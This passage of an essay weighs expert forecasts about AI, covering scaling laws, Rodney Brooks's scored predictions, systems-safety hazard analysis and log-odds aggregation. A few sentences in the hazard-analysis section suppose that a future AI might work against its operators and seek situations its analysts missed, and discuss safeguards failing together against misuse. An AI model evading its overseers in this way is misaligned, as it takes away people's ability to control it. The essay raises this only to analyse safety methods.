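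Deutsch's better defence is that he asked for explanations, and a proof need not explain anything. De Toffoli and Duede argue that an intelligible proof lets people see for themselves that a theorem is true. Few people can yet do that with this proof. Rubinstein's guide to it runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. But Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and if mathematicians find new explanations in them, Deutsch's claim about existing techniques will look less plausible. Deutsch never said what achievement would count against that claim, so the dispute could go on for a long time.

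The proof is weaker evidence about AI's other abilities. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is also evidence about what AI can do rather than about whether it will cause a catastrophe, although Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

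People closer to the subject than Penrose or Deutsch were also surprised. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she did not predict AI's ability to solve major problems and did not believe in it until she saw it herself in late July.

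### Warnings without a date

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking published an article in The Independent with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

The four make a good argument for taking precautions. In a passage that Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously*, they ask what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply that they'd leave the lights on, yet hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI. The analogy assumes a rough arrival date, which their article doesn't defend. But preparing can make sense even if the chance of arrival is small,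 so the argument doesn't depend heavily on the date.

However, no outcome could prove the warning wrong as a forecast. If people build such an AI and disaster follows, the authors were right. If no disaster follows, they can still claim to be right, because people must have learned to avoid the risks. If nobody builds one, the warning never applied.

Hawking's BBC interview that December has the same problem. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. Like Dario Amodei's "could come as early as 2026", Hawking's claim is compatible with any outcome, and unlike Amodei's, it doesn't include a date. Readers can only judge the reasons Hawking gave, which his work on black holes does not strengthen.

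The 2014 article did include one modest forecast. After listing recent successes such as self-driving cars and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it said that the coming decades would probably bring much more impressive ones. Twelve years later, that forecast is clearly right. But Russell, a co-author, was an AI researcher, so the forecast's success is not good evidence that physicists can forecast AI.

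### Physicists who measured the trend

Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan both moved from theoretical physics into AI and later helped found Anthropic. In January 2020, they and eight colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted text.

Their measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p over the words in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Models predict pieces of words, not whole words.) A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3, and one that always gave it one in seven would have a loss of about 2.

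The team found that the loss fell along a simple curve as the models grew:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in N reduces the loss by the same proportion, about 16%. The loss followed similar laws for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with 0.050. Each law holds only while the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. Some of the trends continued across more than seven orders of magnitude.

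Forecasters have drawn several conclusions from these laws, and not all of them have held up equally well.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The loss of a large model is predictable from small ones | Right: OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power |
| Extra computing power should go mostly into larger models | Wrong: in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla beat a model four times its size by training on more text, with the same computing power |
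| Models will become more capable as they grow | Right so far, although other methods now contribute |
| General AI will arrive by a particular year | Mostly unresolved |

DeepMind's researchers also changed the formula. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so they added a floor below which the loss can't fall:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. Extrapolating the 2020 formula far beyond the data would have given a loss close to zero, which is impossible. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues had themselves said that the trends must eventually level off.

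The scaling laws predict a model's loss, not the abilities people care about. A forecaster who knew GPT-4's loss in advance would still have needed a separate argument about which exams it would pass. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from training models to reason at length, which the 2020 formula doesn't describe. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't confirm the power law, though it is evidence against the prediction that language models would stall.

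The scaling laws are a good example of transfer from physics, where looking for power laws is a familiar habit. Kaplan and McCandlish ran experiments to find out whether neural networks follow such laws, rather than concluding from physics that they must. This is the sort of learning that Ballantyne recommends to trespassers, and by 2020 the two were AI researchers. The discovery did not require physicists, though. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the technology company Baidu had found similar power laws in translation, speech and image recognition.

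Physicists who only used neural networks as tools were in a much weaker position. One commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog post about his own forecasting errors recalled applying neural networks to particle physics 20 years earlier. Those networks had 10 to 20 artificial neurons in the middle layer, and the commenter wrote that they would never have predicted what ChatGPT can do.

### What Aaronson missed

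Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might take thousands of years. His uncertainty, he said, was "in the exponent". In late 2023, he said in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take more seriously the possibility that AI could transform civilisation within the next decade.

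He thinks his error was to demand evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected little change. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that in 2009 someone was so unsure of the exponent that they gave equal probability to each factor of ten between 1 and 10,000 years for the arrival of superhuman AI. The chance of it arriving within 17 years, by 2026, would be log₁₀(17)/4, or about 31%. If the range started at 10 years instead, the chance would be about 8%. Both figures are too high to ignore, and they differ only because of the choice of starting point.

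Aaronson also claims that, even with hindsight, he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. This seems right for 2009. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, commented that the theory of the time suggested such progress should have been impossible with any known method.

The claim is weaker for later years. People can extend a measured trend without knowing why it holds, and by 2020 such a trend existed. Aaronson says he changed his mind sharply during the pandemic, after seeing the evidence, and he then worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years. That makes him a better guide than someone who still defended the old view, such as the physicist Mark Srednicki. Srednicki commented in 2023 that Aaronson's 2009 position was still correct and that he saw no sign that human-level AI was close.

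Unlike Penrose and Deutsch, Srednicki proposed a test. He wanted an AI to find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, an older result about how often primes occur, given only the elementary facts needed for it. That proof is almost certainly in current models' training data, so proving the Riemann hypothesis, though far harder, does not strictly pass his test.

In 2014 it occurred to Aaronson that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet should be vastly better than existing ones. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason that he didn't know. Perhaps they did, since computers were slower then and the network design behind today's chatbots dates from 2017. But Aaronson, an expert in an adjacent field, would have forecast better if he had trusted his own idea instead of deferring to AI researchers.

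Aaronson's best-known number deserves much less trust. He once gave a 2% probability that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity in the classic way, by pursuing some arbitrary goal. He explained, not very seriously, that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends in the AI safety community would consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends would (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022). The ordinary average of the two figures is about 25%, so his estimate depended more on his choice of average than on his expertise in computer science.

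## Engineers on reliability, deployment and accidents

Physicists and computer scientists mostly argue about what machines can do and when they will first do it. Engineers who build products know more about what happens next, when a machine that worked once has to work for thousands of customers, and about how it fails then. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published more than 40 dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He is an AI researcher when he forecasts robots and an adjacent-field expert when he forecasts large language models, so his record shows how one forecaster did inside and outside his own field with predictions made on the same day.

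### From a demonstration to a dependable product

Brooks (2018) wrote in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone shows that it works. He recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that his own research from about 40 years ago took 30 years to start becoming practical and is only now leading to new uses in drones and farm robots.

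He also has a rule of thumb with numbers in it. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks (2025) wrote that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each extra nine. For a reliability of n nines, that gives:

Years after the demonstration ≈ 10 × (n − 2)

Rodney Brooks estimates that robots take ten years to reach 99.9% reliability (three nines) and 40 years to reach 99.9999% (six nines). He thinks robots that do real work need four to six nines. A robot that does 100 jobs a day fails about once every ten days at three nines and about once every 27 years at six.

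Reliability matters just as much for software that works through many steps. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An AI agent that looks nearly perfect in a short demonstration could therefore fail at most long tasks. These figures assume that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. If something can catch the errors, an unreliable system can still produce a reliable result, as when Lean rejected Claude's mistakes in the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

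The ten-year rule is hard to test because the result depends on which demonstration you count from. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and his first ride in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. By 2024, 37 years after the talk and 12 years after the ride, he was a regular Waymo passenger in San Francisco.

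In the same essay, Brooks says that even software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, is an obvious counterexample. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that the reader was wrong to think this time is different, which barely addresses the evidence. His claim is more plausible for companies that have to rebuild their operations around a new tool than for people who only have to open a web page.

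### What a "no earlier than" date predicts

Brooks attached three kinds of date to his predictions. "NET 2025" means no earlier than 2025, "BY 2025" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Brooks (2020) counts a NET 2019 prediction as right if the event did not happen in 2018 or earlier.

A NET prediction therefore fails only if the event happens before the stated date, and it holds even if the event never happens. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he has been right so far, but so would someone who had written "no earlier than 2100". In his July 2026 summary, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) calls the 2027 date "probably wildly optimistic".

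Of the 19 dates in the table of predictions about cars, 15 are NET ("no earlier than"), three are NIML ("not in my lifetime") and one is a deadline, so 18 of the 19 reward pessimism. Brooks gave no probabilities, but suppose NET means a 10% chance of the event happening before the given date. Each NET prediction that holds then gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent, but someone who wrote 2100 every time would get the same score. A window such as "no earlier than 2023 and by 2027" is much more informative because it can fail at either end.

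The NET dates were still useful in 2018 because so many people were promising early ones. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 18 had fallen due and none had come true. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and it had none. Readers who moved from the executives' dates toward Brooks's would have been much closer to the truth. (Executives with cars to sell are fairly easy to beat.)

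His deadlines are a better test of whether he tends to pick late dates. We can now judge four of those for physical technology, all concerning human spaceflight. As he predicted, a private company flew people on a suborbital flight by 2018, and an American rocket took people into orbit by 2021. But a second American company didn't take people into orbit until 2024, two years after his deadline, and suborbital tourist flights will not be running more than once a week by his deadline of the end of 2026. He was right twice and too optimistic twice, which we wouldn't expect if he habitually picked late dates.

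### Brooks's marks and a stricter reading

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic. In an earlier scorecard, he counted 14 predictions as right and one as too pessimistic. The table compares his marks with a reading based only on the predictions' wording.

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Brooks's verdict | Stricter reading |
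|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | 3 cities at the end of 2024, 14 by September 2026 | Right | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 | Right, marked early | Probably right, but not yet due |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | NET 2032 | Waymo ran something close to this in San Francisco by 2024, with remote helpers | Not what people had promised | Probably wrong, by eight years |
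| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | None | Right | Right |
| Popular press starts to say the deep learning era is over | BY 2020 | An article in The Economist about AI's limits | Right | Doubtful |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | No clear event | Too pessimistic | Cannot be scored |
| Agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models | Right | Undecided |
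| Conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Deployed 2025 | Chatbots with some memory of past conversations | Too optimistic | Arguably right |

Brooks's ten-city prediction is one of his best. Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and passed ten during 2026, only about a year after the earliest date he allowed. He also expected the same cars to be used with human drivers at other times, which has not happened and which he now thinks is unlikely before 2050.

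Brooks marked the fifty-city prediction as right in July 2026, eighteen months before it was due. He reasoned that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had reached 14 cities by 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so it now needs to grow about 3.6-fold in 16 months to reach fifty. If it keeps adding cities at the rate of early 2026, it will have about 32 by the end of 2027, but if it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will pass 100. Steady addition seems more likely, since each city needs its own vehicles, depots and permits. The prediction will therefore probably prove right, but Brooks should have waited before marking it.

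Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere are the hardest case. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't accept it as a miss because people still help the cars. Remote staff advise them, reportedly every mile or two, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that arrive in an unexpected form, and says that in such cases "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions".

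Brooks has a fair argument here. As early as January 2019, long before Waymo's San Francisco service, he had written that "driverless" ruled out a person operating the car remotely. The helpers also cost money, which affects how fast the service can grow. But he agreed to count services with remote helpers for the fifty-city prediction. That did not hurt his result there, but the same rule would make his 2032 prediction a clear miss, unless Waymo's habit of dropping people a little way from home counts in his favor. Anyone who used his forecast to decide whether to become a taxi driver in San Francisco would care much more that the driver's seat was empty than about who was advising the car.

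Brooks's forecasts about household robots are a more straightforward success. He said in January 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step, and in July that nobody had yet done so. He now thinks his dates for products, 2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one, may be too early. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he has seen more of the obstacles than most people. Over the same period, the head of a humanoid robot company predicted robots in 10% of American households by 2030.

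He grades his software predictions more generously. In January 2020 he thought the press was "still not quite at the tipping point" of declaring deep learning over. A year later, Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, counted the prediction that it would do so as met, mainly because of an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". But describing AI's limitations is different from declaring deep learning over. The prediction was also about press coverage, so even if correct, it could have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast about deep learning itself.

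Brooks counts language models as the "next big thing" because they won general attention in 2023, the first year of his window, and because the key paper behind them had already appeared, in 2017, as he said it would have. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. A larger problem is that he predicted something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep neural networks. Brooks himself describes them as networks of the same sort with many more layers. On a strict reading, then, they don't fulfil the prediction, which still has a year to run.

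Brooks marked his prediction about a conversational agent more harshly than he needed to. By 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which seems to meet at least part of the prediction's wording, though people do complain that chatbots repeat themselves. He marked it as too optimistic because he wants an agent with episodic memory and probably a model that keeps updating, neither of which he had mentioned in 2018. He tends to judge that machines have fallen short, which improves his score on most predictions but lowers it on this one.

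### Hardware and software

Brooks's worst misjudgments about software aren't in the tables. In January 2021 he compared OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to a ouija board and said its ramblings would keep it from being "part of any serious product". Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3. He also wrote that 2020 had brought no big milestones in AI, although it was the year of GPT-3 and of the scaling laws that Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues measured. A reader's comment at the time was a better guide to the next five years than the scorecard. The reader pointed out that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without specific training and asked Brooks to address how such models improve with size.

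His later warnings also did badly, though he worded them more carefully. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him saying that another AI winter, meaning a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later it has not come. In January 2025 he wrote that we were not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs. This is literally true, since scientists still have their jobs, but it would hardly have led a reader to expect AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem the following year.

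Brooks's record is clearly better on physical deployment than on software capability. Over most of his 50 years in AI, he learned to discount impressive demonstrations. He discounted those of language models too much, likely because he applied the same lesson to them as to robots. A robot that fails one time in a hundred is useless in a warehouse, and fixing it can take a decade of mechanical work. But a chatbot that fails one time in ten can still be worth using because the user can ask again, and its maker can send an improved version to everyone overnight.

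The comparison can't prove that expertise made the difference. Robots progressed slowly after 2018 and language models progressed quickly, so someone who knew nothing and doubted everything would show the same pattern. But Brooks named particular obstacles in advance, such as steps, clutter and the last ten yards of a delivery, which counts in favour of expertise. Hardware can also progress quickly. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, and he says he did not foresee anything like it.

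He does sometimes recognise the limits of his knowledge. He nearly included a prediction about when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but dropped it because he had no expertise in pricing cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin was then trading at about $13,000 and has since risen far higher. It was harder for him to recognise that language models were outside his expertise, because he had started a master's degree in machine learning in 1976.

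### Accidents in which nothing breaks

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked busy junctions. The company had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a check Waymo said it had added out of caution when its fleet was small. During the outage the cars sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, which kept cars waiting.

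No part of Waymo's system had broken. The cars requested help as designed, and the staff answered as fast as they could. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has spent decades studying accidents of this kind. In an MIT article reprinted by Quality Digest (2012), she said that growing complexity makes systems more vulnerable to accidents and that traditional safety engineering is not very effective for new, fast-changing systems. In her slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024), she argues that engineers should spend less effort on preventing individual parts from failing and more on enforcing limits on how the whole system behaves.

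On her account, an accident is a failure of control. The system includes the machine, its operators, the managers who set their targets and the regulators who oversee the managers, and each level is supposed to keep the one below within safe limits. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
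2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including cases where every part works as intended.

For Waymo, one loss would be a fire engine stuck behind stationary cars. One command is the remote worker's permission to cross, and in step 3 an analyst would consider what happens if it comes late. In step 4, the analyst would look for events that make many cars request permission at once, and a citywide power cut is an obvious one. Waymo said it would let the cars act more decisively during outages. The analysis also applies to that remedy, so somebody should ask what the confirmations had been protecting against.

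The method finds similar problems in other industries. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 master's thesis at MIT applied it to plans for partly automated high-speed trains in Japan. In one scenario, a train departed while a passenger stood undetected between it and the platform doors. In another, spoken instructions that conflicted with the signals delayed the driver. Both could happen without any component failing. In 2024, experts from several aviation authorities and NASA reported on the method's benefits and limitations after trying it on real systems. Their interest suggests practitioners find it useful, but nobody has scored its warnings the way researchers score forecasts.

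### Hazard analysis applied to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has done the most to bring Leveson's ideas into debates about AI. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from her work. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he used them to criticise the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. He thinks the report looks mainly for technical fixes because it treats safety as a property of the AI model, when safety depends on the whole system of models, software, users and institutions.

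Dobbe also objects to confusing safety with reliability. A language model that follows instructions every time is reliable, but it can still help a fraudster. Dobbe points out that the International AI Safety Report itself found that technical tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. For safety engineers, this is a familiar reason to study the setting where a product is used as well as the product.

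Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to cover both an AI system's operation and the company process that produces it, because existing methods tend to examine the training data or the model in isolation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced models. It argues that studying a complex system's components separately will miss hazards that come from their interaction.

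Interactions between safeguards affect the probability that they all fail. Suppose a company has two safeguards against misuse, and each misses one attack in 100. If their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If both are language models with the same blind spot, as many as one in 100 may get past both, and an estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of 100. A forecaster who gets a low risk by multiplying several small numbers should be able to explain why the safeguards would not fail together.

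Heidy Khlaaf, another systems safety engineer, worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2022 hazard analysis of models that write code. In 2023 she argued that AI developers should borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. An AI model's domain might include summarising hospital notes but not recommending doses. Evaluators can then ask whether the model is safe for that use, which is a much clearer question than whether it is safe in general.

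### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model will not help novices make a biological weapon. It then divides the main claim into smaller ones, such as that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that filters block dangerous requests, and that staff will notice attempts to get around the filters. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and critics can challenge any of them.

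This is better than a bare probability because readers can see which assumption they disagree with. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. But the evidence is often weaker for AI than for older machines, and testing can't make up the difference because it would take too many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/p tests without a failure. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

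Aircraft designers face the same arithmetic, so they also rely on knowing how the parts work and why they should hold. Nobody understands the inside of a large neural network that well. A safety case for an advanced model therefore has to depend more on the conditions around the model, such as who can use it, what it can access and who monitors it.

Safety cases can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it was supposed to find, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company that writes its own safety case while competing to release a model has a similar incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

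### When nobody can specify the system

Many AI researchers would object that hazard analysis suits machines whose behaviour engineers can specify, such as a railway signal with a short list of correct actions. A general-purpose model has no such list, its developers trained its behaviour instead of designing it, and people keep finding new uses for it. If a future system worked against its operators, it might also look for situations the analysts had left out.

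The engineers reply, in part, that the objection proves their point. Leveson writes of a "curse of flexibility": software is so easy to extend that people give it more functions than they can understand or control. Dobbe applies this to general-purpose AI and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Developers can't show that a system is safe unless they can say what it should do, so they should narrow its use until they can. The engineers can also say that their method doesn't need a full description of every part. It already covers pilots and train drivers, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify, by limiting what they can do and checking what they have done. In 2023, Ryan Bowers and John Thomas applied it to an aircraft controlled by a neural network.

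The reply works well for a model in a hospital or a cockpit but is less convincing for the systems that worry people most. Pilots are about as intelligent as the people who write their rules, and few try to escape those rules. A company may also face its greatest danger while training or testing a model, before the model has an approved use that could be narrowed. Engineers can still recommend isolating the model and limiting its access, which seem sensible precautions, but they have no long record of containing anything more capable than themselves.

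Dobbe's conclusion also isn't a forecast, because "Nobody can show that this is safe" is compatible with either a 1% or a 90% chance of disaster. STPA produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so a forecaster can use it to decide what to consider under failure, and sometimes under severity, but not to set a probability.

Hazard analysis is even less useful for predicting when new capabilities will arrive. By Watson's test of whether an expert has the expertise that a particular claim requires, Leveson and Dobbe are well qualified to identify a gap between a company's monitoring staff and its automatic safeguards. A hazard analysis of the Waymo fleet could have predicted the jam in San Francisco without predicting how many cities Waymo would reach, and a similar analysis of a language model would not have predicted when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

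## Turning expertise and track record into a weight

A reader who decides that Leveson is worth hearing on safeguards, or that Brooks is better on robots than on chatbots, still has to work out how far to move toward either of them. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) covers an earlier step, how someone who can't judge a subject can choose between people who claim to know it. The five signs of a trustworthy expert that Levy examined come from this paper, and all exist in some form for AI risk.

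| Evidence | What readers can find on AI risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Essays, debates and interviews | Fluent speakers can seem better informed than they are |
| Agreement from other experts | Surveys and open letters | Experts copy each other, and people choose whether to sign |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Prizes, posts and citations | They usually reward discoveries, often in another field |
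| Interests and biases | Employers, shareholdings, books | Nearly everyone has some |
| Track records | Scored forecasts of capability, fewer of deployment | None for catastrophe |

Much of an expert's argument consists of claims that a novice can't check. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to. Levy disagrees because he expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts who lack their debating skill, as he thinks happens in arguments about climate change.

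Experts' interests can greatly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. With AI, it is harder to tell in which direction an interest might bias someone. A company that warns about its own product may frighten customers or impress investors. Safety organisations need donors who take the danger seriously, and some well-known sceptics have books to sell.

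Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. For example, only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Anyone can likewise check a forecast of AI test scores once the scores are published. Levy replies that when track records are this easy to check, people have usually checked them already and settled the dispute. AI is partly an exception because many of the records are too new to have settled any disputes.

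### Weights in log-odds

Treating a weight as a fraction of the distance between two probabilities works badly for rare events. In percentage points, 10% is closer to 1% than to 20%, but an expert who says 1% disagrees with a reader at 10% much more strongly than an expert who says 20% does.

Log-odds fix this. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. Evidence multiplies the odds, so in log-odds it adds, and a given piece of evidence moves everyone by the same distance wherever they started. The rule is:

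new = prior + w × (expert − prior)

All three quantities are in log-odds. A reader with w = 0 ignores the expert, and one with w = 1 adopts the expert's figure. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the reader's prior is 10% (log-odds of −2.20) and an expert says 1% (−4.60). The gap is −2.40. If the expert's weight w is 0.1, the new log-odds are −2.44, or about 8.0%. If w is 0.5, they are −3.40, or about 3.2%. Averaging the two probabilities directly would give 5.5%.

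High forecasts have less influence when the averaging is done in log-odds. The reader who started at 5% and moved toward Tegmark's 90% reached 13.5% or 47.5% by averaging probabilities, depending on the weight. With the same weights in log-odds, the results are 8.1% and 41%.

The rule fails if an expert says 0% or 100%. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so giving that expert any weight makes the combined forecast 0% too. A safer approach is to treat 0% as a small probability that the expert rounded down.

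### How little a short record proves

Readers might hope to read w off a forecaster's record, but most records are too short. Suppose that a forecaster's Brier scores on single questions vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the questions are independent. The gap between two forecasters' averages over n questions then has a standard error of:

0.25 × √(2/n)

For ten questions, the standard error of the difference between two forecasters' average scores is about 0.11. If one forecaster averages 0.20 and the other 0.25, the gap of 0.05 is less than half a standard error, which is too small to show who is better. Even if the first really is better by 0.05, the second will come out ahead in about a third of ten-question contests. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 200 questions.

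This figure is lower when both people answer the same questions, because hard questions hurt both scores and so affect the gap between them less. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 100 questions are enough. But questions about AI tend to overlap, as the tournament's four results on AI tests did. Overlap raises the figure, because ten overlapping questions may carry no more information than three or four separate ones.

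A contest in spring 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from a track record who forecasts better. The forecasting site Metaculus set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them. On the site's scoring scale, where zero would have been a tie, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Because that interval includes zero, the result is compatible with either team being better.

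Short records still count for something. A reader can believe part of an observed advantage and put the rest down to luck. If true skill varies between forecasters with a standard deviation of s, the share to believe is roughly:

s² / (s² + 0.25²/n)

Nobody has measured s for AI forecasts, but 0.05 seems a reasonable guess. The share is then 80% after 100 questions, 29% after ten and 4% after one. Someone who beats the average forecaster by 0.05 over ten questions is probably better by about 0.014. One famous success, such as predicting that a machine would win at some game by a given year, should hardly affect the weight.

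### When ten experts count as one

Reputation and short track records leave a lot of doubt about any one expert, so people naturally look for agreement among several. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds evidence. Suppose an expert would believe a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds by four, which raises a reader's probability from 10% to 31%. If an equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again, raising the probability to 64%. But if the second expert would have agreed with the first whether or not the claim was true, the probability should stay at 31%.

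A second expert who goes along with the first only 40% of the time still adds nothing if that rate is the same for true claims and false ones.

Most colleagues fall somewhere between copying and complete independence. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, they are worth this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten experts whose errors correlate at r = 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent experts, and adding more could never raise that above 1.25. At r = 0.2, the same ten would be worth 3.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula behind these figures, from the statistician Leslie Kish, to nine AI models that judged the same texts. Their errors were so similar that the nine models amounted to about two independent judges.

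Having independent errors can increase the weight an adjacent-field expert deserves. Suppose ten AI researchers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two researchers' errors is 0.8. An outsider is as accurate as each of them, but the outsider's errors are independent of theirs. The most accurate weighted average gives the outsider 45% of the weight and splits the other 55% among the researchers. If the outsider's errors have twice the variance, the outsider's share falls to 29%, about four times each researcher's share.

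Studies of AI forecasters have found this effect. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a group more than a stronger one who duplicates the others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues looked for the best combinations of language models and found that Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions had less in common with those of other leading models.

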